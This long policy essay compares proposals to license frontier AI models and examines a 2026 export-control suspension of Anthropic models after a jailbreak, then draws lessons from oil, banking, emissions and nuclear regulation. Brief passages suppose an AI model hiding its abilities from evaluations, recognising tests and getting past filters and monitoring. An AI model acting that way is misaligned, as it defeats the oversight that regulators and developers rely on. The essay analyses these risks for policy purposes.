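ControlAI's plan would require developers to get a licence from a regulator before training a model with more than 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to explain how they would reduce the danger, including how they would shut the model down if the risk became unacceptable. Data centres and cloud companies with a capacity above 10^17 operations a second would need their own licence and would have to check who their customers were, which would make it hard to train a large model in secret. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can reach that rate,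 but they would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the licence would burden many data centres that could not train a frontier model alone.

Once a model has been built, Anthropic would have independent evaluators test it for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The evaluators would read the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and ask about its safeguards. They would then state in a published review whether they agreed with the developer's assessment.

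The authority then makes its decision. If it does nothing, the developer has to wait under ControlAI's plan but can release the model under Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's framework bars release only if the agency finds a specific violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

OpenAI's blueprint, also published in June, would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, before a model is released. But CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases under ControlAI's plan but not under OpenAI's.

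Approval can come with conditions. A regulator might restrict a model to vetted customers, require certain filters or forbid the developer from publishing the weights. According to DW, the US government informally asked OpenAI in mid-2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A developer that the agency rules against needs a way to appeal. Anthropic suggests either expedited court review or requiring the agency to win a lawsuit before it could impose any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

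The regulator can also revoke a licence. ControlAI's proposed regulator could delete the systems of a developer that broke its prohibitions and pursue criminal charges. Anthropic's proposed agency could, in extreme cases, make a developer restrict a model that people were already using. Neither could retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, which is the best argument for deciding whether to approve a model before its release.

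### What the proposals fix and what they grade

Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take. In June Amodei went further. He wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, which it certifies and can ground. Under his proposal, a government could block or reverse the release of a model, but only because of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework.

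The September essay called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic was committing to do. It also called for democratic countries to coordinate limits on unchecked progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

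At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Mynavi News summarises them, developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and authorities could block any of these steps. That would close the gap in EU law for models that are never released.

The most novel principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. After a large jump in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research. If a developer finished a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the cycle, and a wait of 60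 to 90 days would take up a third to a half.

The waiting period is less simple than it looks, because officials would have to decide which jumps are large and what counts as improving the next model. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Staff could easily use a new model for forbidden research without anyone outside noticing, so the rule would depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

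In September, after its agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does" (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, The Business Times). It wanted Congress to require common testing standards, independent assessments, incident reports and cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists evaluation "gates" before deployment. If these gates followed the June blueprint, a model could fail its evaluation and still go on sale.

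| Proposal | The same for every covered developer | Graded by danger | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A licence before training, and bans on four kinds of AI | Automatic approval for applications that add no significant capability | The developer waits |
| Anthropic, June | Outside evaluation, a risk report every six months, and incident reports within 15 days | Security measures, and remedies from fines to restrictions on use | The release goes ahead |
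| Amodei, November | Risk assessments before training, internal use and release | Safety standards that rise with capability, and a wait only after a large jump | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI, June | Evaluation before release and a yearly audit | Assessments and safeguards suited to how the developer deploys the model | The release goes ahead after a deadline |

ControlAI's bans are the most uniform requirements in the table. They apply even to models below the compute threshold, and they forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI without a safety case, AI that can escape its designated environment, and AI that improves other AI. Some are less definite than they sound. There is no agreed test for whether AI surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The ban on escape extends to authorised access to outside networks if the regulator deems it unsafe,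 so it works as a principle that the regulator interprets. The ban on AI that improves other AI is clearer, but developers already do what it forbids every day.

OpenAI's blueprint has the same difficulty. Khan notes that it never defines "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term, and that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

The blueprint would also have overridden state laws on frontier safety. If Congress did that before CAISI's tests were ready, Khan warns, developers might for a time face no working state or federal law. Anthropic would accept Congress overriding state law only if the federal regime were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. By September OpenAI was supporting state legislation until Congress acted.

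Some politicians think none of this goes far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### When a delay is worth its cost

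An official deciding whether to hold back a model can compare the expected loss from release with the cost of delay. Delay pays if

p × D > C

where p is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe if its developer released it now, D is the damage, and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 0.1%, D is $1 trillion and C is $500 million. The expected loss is $1 billion, so delay pays. If p is only 0.01%, the expected loss is $100 million and the official should let the model go. The two sides are equal when p is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

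This assumes that the delay removes the danger. If the official uses the time to run a test that misses half of the dangerous models, the delay prevents only half of the expected loss. At 0.1%, the delay then saves $500 million, which equals its cost, and at 0.01% it saves $50 million, a tenth of its cost.

A model that passes such a test may also still be dangerous. If safe models always pass, a pass lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 0.05%, which leaves an expected loss of about $500 million. A second test that caught half of the remaining dangerous models would cut the expected loss by another $250 million and would be worth running if it cost less than that. But a model that hid its abilities from the first test might hide them from the second too.

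As with demands for tests, the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows, so the burden of proof will determine many decisions. Doubt would favour delay under ControlAI's proposal, which would make the developer prove that its model is safe, and release under Anthropic's, which would require a finding of significant risk.

The official also has to decide whose losses to count in C. If customers move to a competitor during the delay, the competitor gains most of what the developer loses. The public mainly loses the benefits of having the model sooner, which might include faster medical research or better defences against hackers. If a less careful developer is about to release something similar, holding back one model prevents less of the danger. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so during a long delay in the United States alone,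 each extra month would add less safety.

### What approval would cost, and who would pay

No Western government has run a licensing scheme for frontier models, so nobody has measured what one would cost. The available figures cover parts of the burden, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. At the low end, Winter and Bullock, who favour light regulation, expected a federal reporting rule to require an occasional email. At the high end is the $1.9 million laboratory trial in METR's post. That would be about 0.4% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 19% for a start-up that earned $10 million.

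Amodei's figure of 95% comes from Anthropic, which the law would regulate, and it describes how the company divided its effort, not how much it spent. Its recent staffing changes give a better idea of the amount. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and is moving more than 100 others. If 100 staff each cost $500,000 a year, an invented figure, the total would be $50 million a year. Anthropic chose to make these moves, so the sum indicates what careful development might cost, and a law would add less for a company that was already careful. The largest cost would probably come from delay.

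Outside testing also puts a developer's secrets at risk. An evaluator can test a model on the developer's own servers without copying the weights, but thorough testing may require a version without safeguards, which a thief would value. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, and would require stronger security for access to more dangerous material. These precautions reduce the risk, but outside testing still gives thieves more people and systems to target.

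Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would write its public report and decide which trade secrets and security details to remove. Khan argues that almost anything could be put in these categories, and proposes that the developer also file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator.

Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, and he wants those agencies to speed up. If an AI regulator took even one year, newer models would often have overtaken the ones it approved. OpenAI's deadline prevents this but allows an untested model to be released. Once the deadline passed, a law could instead limit release to a small group of vetted customers until the tests were finished.

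Proposals usually address worries about small firms by exempting them. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and either has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. OpenAI would cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. ControlAI has no exemption for small firms, though its automatic approvals would spare most firms that adapt a licensed model.

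NDTV reports that critics close to the White House think OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. It is weaker for very small firms, which the rules would exempt, than for a growing challenger. Khan compares the required audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Shared funding for evaluators, which Anthropic suggests, could reduce the start-up's costs if the largest companies paid most of it.

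Exemptions also cover small firms that fine-tune models on virology data. OpenAI went further and asked Congress not to use a national framework to restrict open models. Leaving these models unrestricted would help researchers and small developers, but it would also remove the need for approval for the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects most to the concentration of power. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave well and none on the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. This is unfair to the earlier proposals. In his June essay, Amodei called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic's framework includes several such protections. For example, the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and could be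 barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Each of these protections removes some of the power that makes licensing attractive. An agency that cannot act on its own assessment might be unable to stop a release while it waited for an evaluator to confirm what its intelligence services already knew. Still, officials can do considerable damage without a licensing law, as Anthropic found in the same month.

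### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and DW reported that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

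The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that Amazon had reported. Anthropic maintained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work in cybersecurity. It also argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026*. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

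Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested the new safeguards. The department withdrew its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. CyberScoop noted that the filter would flag more harmless coding requests and probably make it harder to use Fable 5 to defend computer systems.

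The episode shows that speed is one advantage of discretion. The government acted within days of the model's release, even though no legislature had written a rule about this jailbreak. The pressure also produced a better safeguard in under three weeks. If the officials were right about the danger, a slow hearing could have been much worse.

But export controls were poorly suited to the problem. They restricted people by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The order cut off far more people than it named, including American security staff who used the models for defence. Officials had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they would suspend a model, or for what a company must do to have the suspension lifted. FGS Global reported that the two sides began working on a common method for evaluating jailbreaks only after the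 shutdown. "Alignment" with American interests is also a much wider test than safety and could cover a commercial or political dispute.

The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the suspension was justified. A statute requiring the government to give reasons that a court could examine would have helped to settle the question. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a community of security researchers, accepted that states may regulate companies but asked for a more transparent process. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, even though it had just had to switch off its best products. It asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

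People who fear state power have a reason to want some version of this licensing law, because the government intervened without one. The law would help only if it also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose. Otherwise, the government could still use those controls to cut off a licensed developer from its customers.

American legislators have been wary of going that far. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while those that became law stayed close to what companies already did. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill.

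A bipartisan bill introduced after the Hugging Face attack would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This power would at least be based on the danger rather than the user's nationality. But without a definite threshold and a quick appeal, the next developer would have to guess, much as Anthropic did in June.

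## What other hazardous industries show

No government has regulated frontier AI long enough to learn which kind of law prevents catastrophes. Regulators of chemical plants, oil platforms, banks, cars and nuclear reactors have tried most of the designs that AI legislators are considering, and some have decades of results. The evidence varies a lot in quality. Economists have studied factory pollution with large comparison groups, but most of the evidence on platforms, banks and reactors comes from inquiries held after something went wrong.

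### Chemical plants that planned their own cuts

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce the risk. The laws set no target and prescribed no method. Like SB 53, they relied on firms to take seriously the plans they were required to write.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, tested whether firms did so, using records from just over 31,000 factories in states with and without planning laws. Factories in states with planning laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. National trends such as cleaner technology affected both groups, so the larger cut is fairly good evidence that the laws helped. The extra cut was about 30%, but it faded roughly six years after a state adopted its law.

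*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 factories for 16 years and found a smaller effect, with state pollution-prevention programmes cutting releases by 11% to 15%. Some of those programmes were voluntary, so legal compulsion may explain only part of the reduction.

A plausible explanation for the fading is that planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms, as the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns. Managers start by fixing problems they had ignored, and it is harder to keep them interested once the easy fixes run out. People in the offshore oil industry call the result "pencil-whipping", which means documenting a safety system at length without changing much on the platform.

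The factories also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used in large enough quantities. If the reporting threshold was 10,000 pounds a year, a factory that used 10,100 pounds of a solvent and released 1,000 could use 200 pounds less and remove its entire release from the official record, while releasing nearly as much as before. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, reported that such threshold effects might explain up to 40% of the recorded fall in Massachusetts. Thresholds can also make things worse. Under another planning law, some small firms moved hazardous chemicals off site to avoid coverage and kept some of them in unsafe conditions.

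Stavins and Miller's project also modelled when planning laws are likely to cost less than other kinds of regulation. Planning laws do best when firms differ widely, the risk is hard to measure, its extent is uncertain, and fixed rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information. Frontier AI meets all the conditions except perhaps the first, since there are few developers and they build similar models. But a bad plan is also hard to spot when the risk is hard to measure. Bennear could add up pounds of chemicals, but there is no similar way to count the catastrophes that a safety framework prevented.

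If AI developers behave like the factories, safety frameworks will do the most good in their first few years. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so good early results would be weak evidence of how well it will work in 2032.

### Oil platforms under two kinds of law

In July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended replacing Britain's detailed safety rules with goals that operators would have to show they were meeting. Norway had already adopted this approach after a disaster in 1980. Britain has since required a safety case for each installation.

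In a safety case, the operator identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, explains how it will control them, and argues that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". Specialists at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) question the document and work with the operator to improve it. An installation needs an accepted safety case to operate, and the operator must then by law do what it promised. The operator must also review the document thoroughly every five years. SB 53 also makes a developer's promises binding, but no official has to accept them first.

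Britain kept detailed standards alongside its general duties. One regulation simply requires a safe means of evacuation, but under HSE's code of practice there should usually be enough places in enclosed lifeboats for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify a different standard. An operator that follows the code complies with the regulation. The EU's general duties for frontier models and its code of practice work in a broadly similar way.

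The United States kept its detailed rules longer. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Regulation of Offshore Oil Drills* (2013), Bennear called the American approach "belts and suspenders" because the rules required one safety device to back up another. They even prescribed black letters on a yellow background for some warning signs. In April 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history.

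Backup devices help less when one mistake can defeat several of them. Bennear (2012), in *Beyond Belts and Suspenders*, argued that offshore drilling rules neglected human factors that affect all the equipment. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. The regulator had partly recognised this weakness by 2006, when it proposed requiring every operator to have a safety management programme. Its technical rules had not ensured good communication or systematic analysis of hazards. It did not issue the requirement until six months after the explosion.

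The accident set off a debate much like the present one about AI. A national commission wanted stronger technical rules, including for well design, and an approach similar to the safety case. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, criticised the commission for endorsing the British system. Regulators did some of both. The first new regulation added more technical requirements, and the second required each operator to analyse its risks and write a safety programme, as Duke University's Nicholas School recounts.

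At first, American operators could audit their own programmes. Officials found that operators were more interested in producing documents than in using them, and many adopted a standard programme instead of designing one for their own operations. The regulator then required outside audits. It could not accredit the auditors itself, so it left that to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association.

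The two countries still check compliance very differently, as figures from the National Academies show.

| | Britain, 2015 | United States, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Installations | About 320 | More than 2,000 |
| Regulator's staff | About 125 in the offshore division | About 850, including 120 inspectors |
| Inspections | 135 planned | More than 20,000 |
| Typical visit | Two or three days, by a team of specialists | A few hours, often with a checklist |
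| Formal notices | 35, although officials found over 750 problems | Nearly 2,400 |

Each American inspector did about 170 inspections a year, so most must have been quick. A quick visit can establish whether a gas alarm works, but not whether a company has identified all its serious hazards. British regulators bill operators for the time spent reviewing safety cases, which helps pay for specialists. Norwegian regulators sometimes place staff in operators' onshore control rooms, much as Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

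It is harder to establish whether safety cases prevent disasters. Using a single index of gas leaks, fires, well-control problems and other near misses, Norway's regulator estimates that the risk of a major accident fell by about half in a decade. But Norway had adopted its approach long before that decade, so other improvements could explain the fall. British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions believe that the new approach reduced the risk, but they helped to run it. Even deaths are hard to compare, because the British figures leave out helicopter crashes and the American ones include them.

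Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. To see how little that proves, suppose that such disasters happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in T years is

e^(−λT)

If disasters happened on average once every 30 years before the reform, and the reform did nothing, there was still a 37% chance of 30 years without one. If the reform halved the rate, the chance rose to 61%. Thirty years without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence that safety cases work. AI regulators will have the same problem, with fewer years of experience to draw on.

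Drilling companies also work in several countries, so it is hard to tell which country's law changed their behaviour. OpenAI wrote one framework for California, New York and Illinois, so it will be equally hard to attribute changes in its behaviour to any one state's law.

Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, found that Britain, Norway and the United States were converging on a mix of strict liability, detailed rules and required plans, and none relied on general goals alone.

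### Britain's bank regulator before the crash

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated British banks from 2001 under eleven broad principles and many detailed rules. One principle required firms to "maintain adequate financial resources". In the years before the financial crisis, the FSA wanted to rely more on principles and less on rules. Its reasoning resembled the case for letting AI developers choose their own safeguards. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2007 article in which the legal scholar Julia Black and two co-authors explained the idea as a belief that firms and their managers know better than regulators which processes will achieve a regulatory aim.

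Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, got about three-quarters of its funding from financial markets instead of savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the money, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it the following February. The FSA's internal audit, published in March 2008, found that supervisors had allowed up to 36 months between full assessments of the bank. They had not set a programme of corrections for it or pressed its managers hard enough about the bank's dependence on the markets.

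The FSA's principles already covered the problem. A bank that could not survive a few weeks without new loans arguably lacked adequate resources, and the FSA could have told it so. The Turner Review, published by the FSA's new chairman in 2009, criticised the supervisory philosophy that markets would mostly correct themselves and that senior managers were best placed to judge risk. Because of this philosophy, FSA staff had concentrated on a bank's systems and processes and seldom challenged its whole business model.

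Detailed rules also failed. In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own risk models under new international capital rules, which reduced the capital it had to hold. The bank then announced a 30% dividend increase, less than two months before the run. In 2011 the FSA reviewed the much larger failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland and blamed inadequate capital rules as well as its own supervision.

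Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) describes the difficulty of regulating by principles. Principles need credible enforcement, because firms will otherwise ignore them. But if a regulator punishes firms too readily for misjudging a vague principle, they become cautious and start asking for detailed rules. The approach also works best when regulators and firms trust each other, although that trust is one of the things it is supposed to create.

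Supervision therefore seems to have failed more clearly than the principles did. The United States had a more rule-based system and also suffered a banking crisis, so it is hard to blame principles alone. Britain's current regulators still have general principles in their rulebooks, but they supervise banks more closely. They have also added fixed requirements, such as holding enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of severe stress. Such a rule would have made Northern Rock's weakness harder for a passive supervisor to overlook.

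This is a judgement about one regulator during one crisis, and nobody can test whether stricter supervisors applying the same principles would have done better in 2007. But regulators could easily repeat the FSA's error with AI. An official could check that a developer has a risk committee, a testing process and a published framework, as Illinois's auditors will, without asking whether the developer should be building the model at all.

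### Volkswagen and the test everyone knew

American emissions law set a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides and a laboratory procedure for measuring them. Carmakers could use any technology as long as their cars passed. But over the years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added so many requirements that, according to an analysis by Coglianese that Montgomery and colleagues quote, engine makers needed teams of engineers to follow the testing rules.

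Volkswagen's test-detecting software evaded emissions rules for years. In September 2015 the EPA announced that some of the company's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of pollution in normal driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. The legal ban on such software made Volkswagen easier to punish, but it did not help the official test detect the cheating.

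Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit group, found the problem by using portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted many times the limit, while the third generally stayed within it. The causal evidence is unusually clear because the same Volkswagens passed in the laboratory and failed on the road, and the company admitted why.

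Cheating software was part of a wider problem. A 2014 study of new diesel cars from several manufacturers, mostly tested in Europe, found that on the road they emitted about seven times the European limit. A car can pass the test and still exceed the limit in normal driving, without illegal software, if its maker designs it around the test conditions. The EU later added tests on real roads, where traffic, hills and weather vary. The National Academies similarly suggest that any regulator relying on a performance test also watch other measures that the firm is not trying to satisfy.

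This kind of cheating may be harder to prevent in AI. Engineers at Volkswagen had to write the software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise a test during training without anyone intending it. Outside testers also need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, whereas anyone can hire a car and drive it.

### Reactor rules that loosened with knowledge

In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back one another up. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with a detailed rule for older plants. One way to comply was to keep the cables of backup systems more than 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable between them, and install fire detectors and automatic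 extinguishers.

Many existing plants could not easily meet these requirements, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Meanwhile, engineers were getting better at estimating which fires mattered. They multiply the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each safeguard then fails. For example, if a serious fire starts once in 100 years, the extinguishers fail one time in 100 and the remaining cooling system fails one time in 100, the reactor core suffers damage once in a million years:

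10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per year

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for the failures before it. At Browns Ferry, a single fire disabled several systems at once, so multiplying their ordinary failure rates would have made the plant look far too safe.

From 1995 the NRC encouraged wider use of such estimates. Under its 1998 guidance, an operator could propose a change to a plant's requirements and calculate the effect on the risk of core damage. The NRC would treat an increase of less than one in a million a year as very small, though it would also look at safety margins and backup systems. In 2004 it allowed operators to replace the old fire rule with a programme based partly on risk estimates, and those running nearly half of American reactors chose to do so.

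American reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s, and the number of serious safety problems fell. The new approach doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the industry had also set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and larger and more experienced companies had bought many of the plants.

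Flexible regulation also nearly led to disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where a fixed inspection deadline would have been cruder but safer. In late 2001 the NRC was preparing to order the plant to shut down for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. It let the plant keep running until February, partly because of a risk estimate. In March workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal liner to hold in the cooling water. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, later criticised the risk estimate as flawed.

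Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move in the opposite direction, from principles towards rules, as knowledge grows. Both paths make sense, because a regulator that learns which precaution works can require it, and one that learns how much each precaution contributes can let firms drop the useless ones. The American pipeline regulator has followed the path Schuett and colleagues recommend. It first let operators customise their safety programmes, then made its requirements more specific after some operators performed poorly.

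### Inspectors who chose where to go

The best experimental evidence on official discretion comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and two co-authors studied 960 factories there. The state's environmental regulator kept choosing its normal inspections. The researchers arranged for it to make extra inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories, so that those were inspected about twice as often as usual.

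Factories that received random inspections complied only slightly more often, even though no factory could bribe or persuade its way off the list. The regulator's own inspections found more of the extreme polluters, because its staff already had some idea which factories were the dirtiest. They visited half of the factories less than once a year, while those they suspected most might get ten visits.

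The economists estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The experiment showed that the extra random visits achieved little. The threefold estimate is less certain because it depends on a mathematical model of how the regulator chose its targets and how factories responded. The economists also found that the regulator knew too little about actual emissions, and that better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

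In the trial of auditors, by contrast, results improved when factories could no longer choose their own auditors. This is because a factory has a reason to pick a lenient auditor, while an inspector who picks a factory may be trying to find pollution. Officials can still use their discretion badly, as the erratic history of American bank charters showed. A regulator could combine the two methods by choosing most of its inspections and assigning a few at random, which would also reveal what its own choices were missing.

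An AI regulator could inspect all five to ten leading American companies, so it would not need a method for choosing among them. But each company produces far more safety claims, test runs and model updates than anyone could check. A statute that spread inspectors' time evenly over all of these items would waste much of it. To target their work well, inspectors need good information, some of which would come from incident reports and whistleblowers.

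### Which lessons carry over to AI

These industries had advantages that frontier AI lacks. Oil companies and reactor operators could draw on decades of accidents and equipment failures, and their engineers largely agreed on how the machinery worked. Operators often support a safety case by promising to follow accepted industry technical standards. An AI developer has few such standards to cite, so a safety case for a frontier model would contain more untested argument and be harder for officials to judge.

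These industries also changed more slowly than AI. An offshore platform may operate for decades, so reviewing its safety case every five years is reasonable. In less than four years, AI went from GPT-4 to agents that could break into another company's systems. The NRC issued its guidance on risk-informed changes 23 years after the fire at Browns Ferry, and AI regulators are unlikely to have that long.

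The 30% cut in toxic releases and the threefold advantage of targeted inspections are evidence about particular factories, so nobody should expect AI laws to have effects of the same size. The NRC's method does not yet transfer to AI either. A reactor engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from long experience with similar pumps, but nobody has comparable data on how often a model's filters and its developer's monitoring would fail together, especially when an attacker, or the model itself, is trying to get past both. A developer that asked to drop a safeguard because the added risk was below one in a million would have little evidence for that number.

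Learning from disasters poses a similar problem. Bennear found that accidents largely determined when each country adopted its offshore oil and gas rules. The Piper Alpha platform disaster was terrible, but the damage stayed in one place and other platforms became safer afterwards. A government cannot plan to learn about engineered pandemics in the same way.

The lessons about people and organisations hold up better, because they depend less on the technology. AI developers, like oil companies, have reasons to write a generic plan and file it away, so California should expect some frameworks to go unused unless somebody checks how developers use them. American oil regulators had to abandon self-audits within a few years. The FSA's experience suggests that officials need both the power and the confidence to challenge a profitable company's basic strategy. The Volkswagen case is a reason to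 distrust good results on a test that the company knows in advance.

Frontier AI is easier to supervise in one respect, because it has only a handful of leading developers. Britain's 125 offshore staff oversee about 320 installations, and Gujarat's inspectors had many hundreds of factories to visit. A government could give each leading AI developer a permanent team of specialists if it could recruit them, but offshore regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have struggled to match industry salaries.

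Regulators can partly substitute near misses, such as gas leaks that never caught fire, for accident data. Norway builds its risk index from them, and the United States has set up a confidential system for offshore companies and workers to report them. The reporting rules in California and Illinois would not cover many near misses, because they mostly apply only after harm has occurred.
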